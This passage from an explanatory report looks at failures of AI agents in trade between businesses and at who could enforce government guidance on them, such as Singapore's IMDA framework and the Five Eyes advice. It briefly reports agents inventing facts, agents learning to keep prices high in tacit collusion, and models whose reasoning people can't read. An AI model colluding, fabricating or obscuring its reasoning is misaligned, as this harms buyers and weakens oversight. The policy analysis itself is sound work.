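Some evidence supports the hope that better models will remove most failures. Agents complete far more airline tasks than they did in 2024, even allowing for changes to the tests, and better models should invent fewer facts and ask more of the right questions. But Reid and colleagues point out that agents work best in software development, where a program can check the result and errors show up quickly. A misunderstanding about a delivery date may go unnoticed until stock runs out.

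Other failures may not shrink as models improve. A more capable agent could discover sooner that holding prices up is profitable, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. Training for performance can also make agents harder to supervise. Reid and colleagues note that the documentation for Anthropic's Fable 5 model discusses the model's tendency to produce reasoning that people can't read. Better models should reduce unintentional mistakes, but a supplier would still have reason to use a better model against the buyer.

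### Who could enforce the official guidance

Governments have published advice on all this, but most of it has no direct legal force.

| Source | What it asks for | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Options including shared definitions, joint tests, incident reports and common monitoring | The companies through their contract, or a platform through its terms |
| IMDA | Limits on risk, human accountability and meaningful oversight | Nobody directly, since compliance is voluntary |
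| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Low-risk tasks, minimal permissions and human approval for high-impact actions | Nobody directly, since it is general guidance |

Singapore's framework mainly concerns what one organisation does with the agents it deploys, including those it gets from others. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May 2026 update added case studies on systems with several agents, third-party agents and automation bias (people's tendency to trust automated output too much). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, although the framework is voluntary.

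The five countries' guidance asks for more security measures, including a common log of all exchanges between agents. A company can require these measures of its own agents, but to get them from a supplier, it has to put them in the contract. It can then sue for breach if the supplier ignores them. A government could do this on a larger scale by requiring the measures of every company that sells to it.

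Reid and colleagues address dealings between organisations most directly, but they offer options for companies rather than policy recommendations. A contract between a buyer and its supplier can enforce most of those options, but tacit collusion is harder to deal with. In the United States and the European Union, companies that follow each other's prices without any agreement or contact generally don't break competition law. A marketplace can still ban the practice in its terms and suspend the sellers' agents. A private tender may have no marketplace to do that, and the buyer's contract with each supplier can't forbid an agent from learning that price cuts are unprofitable.
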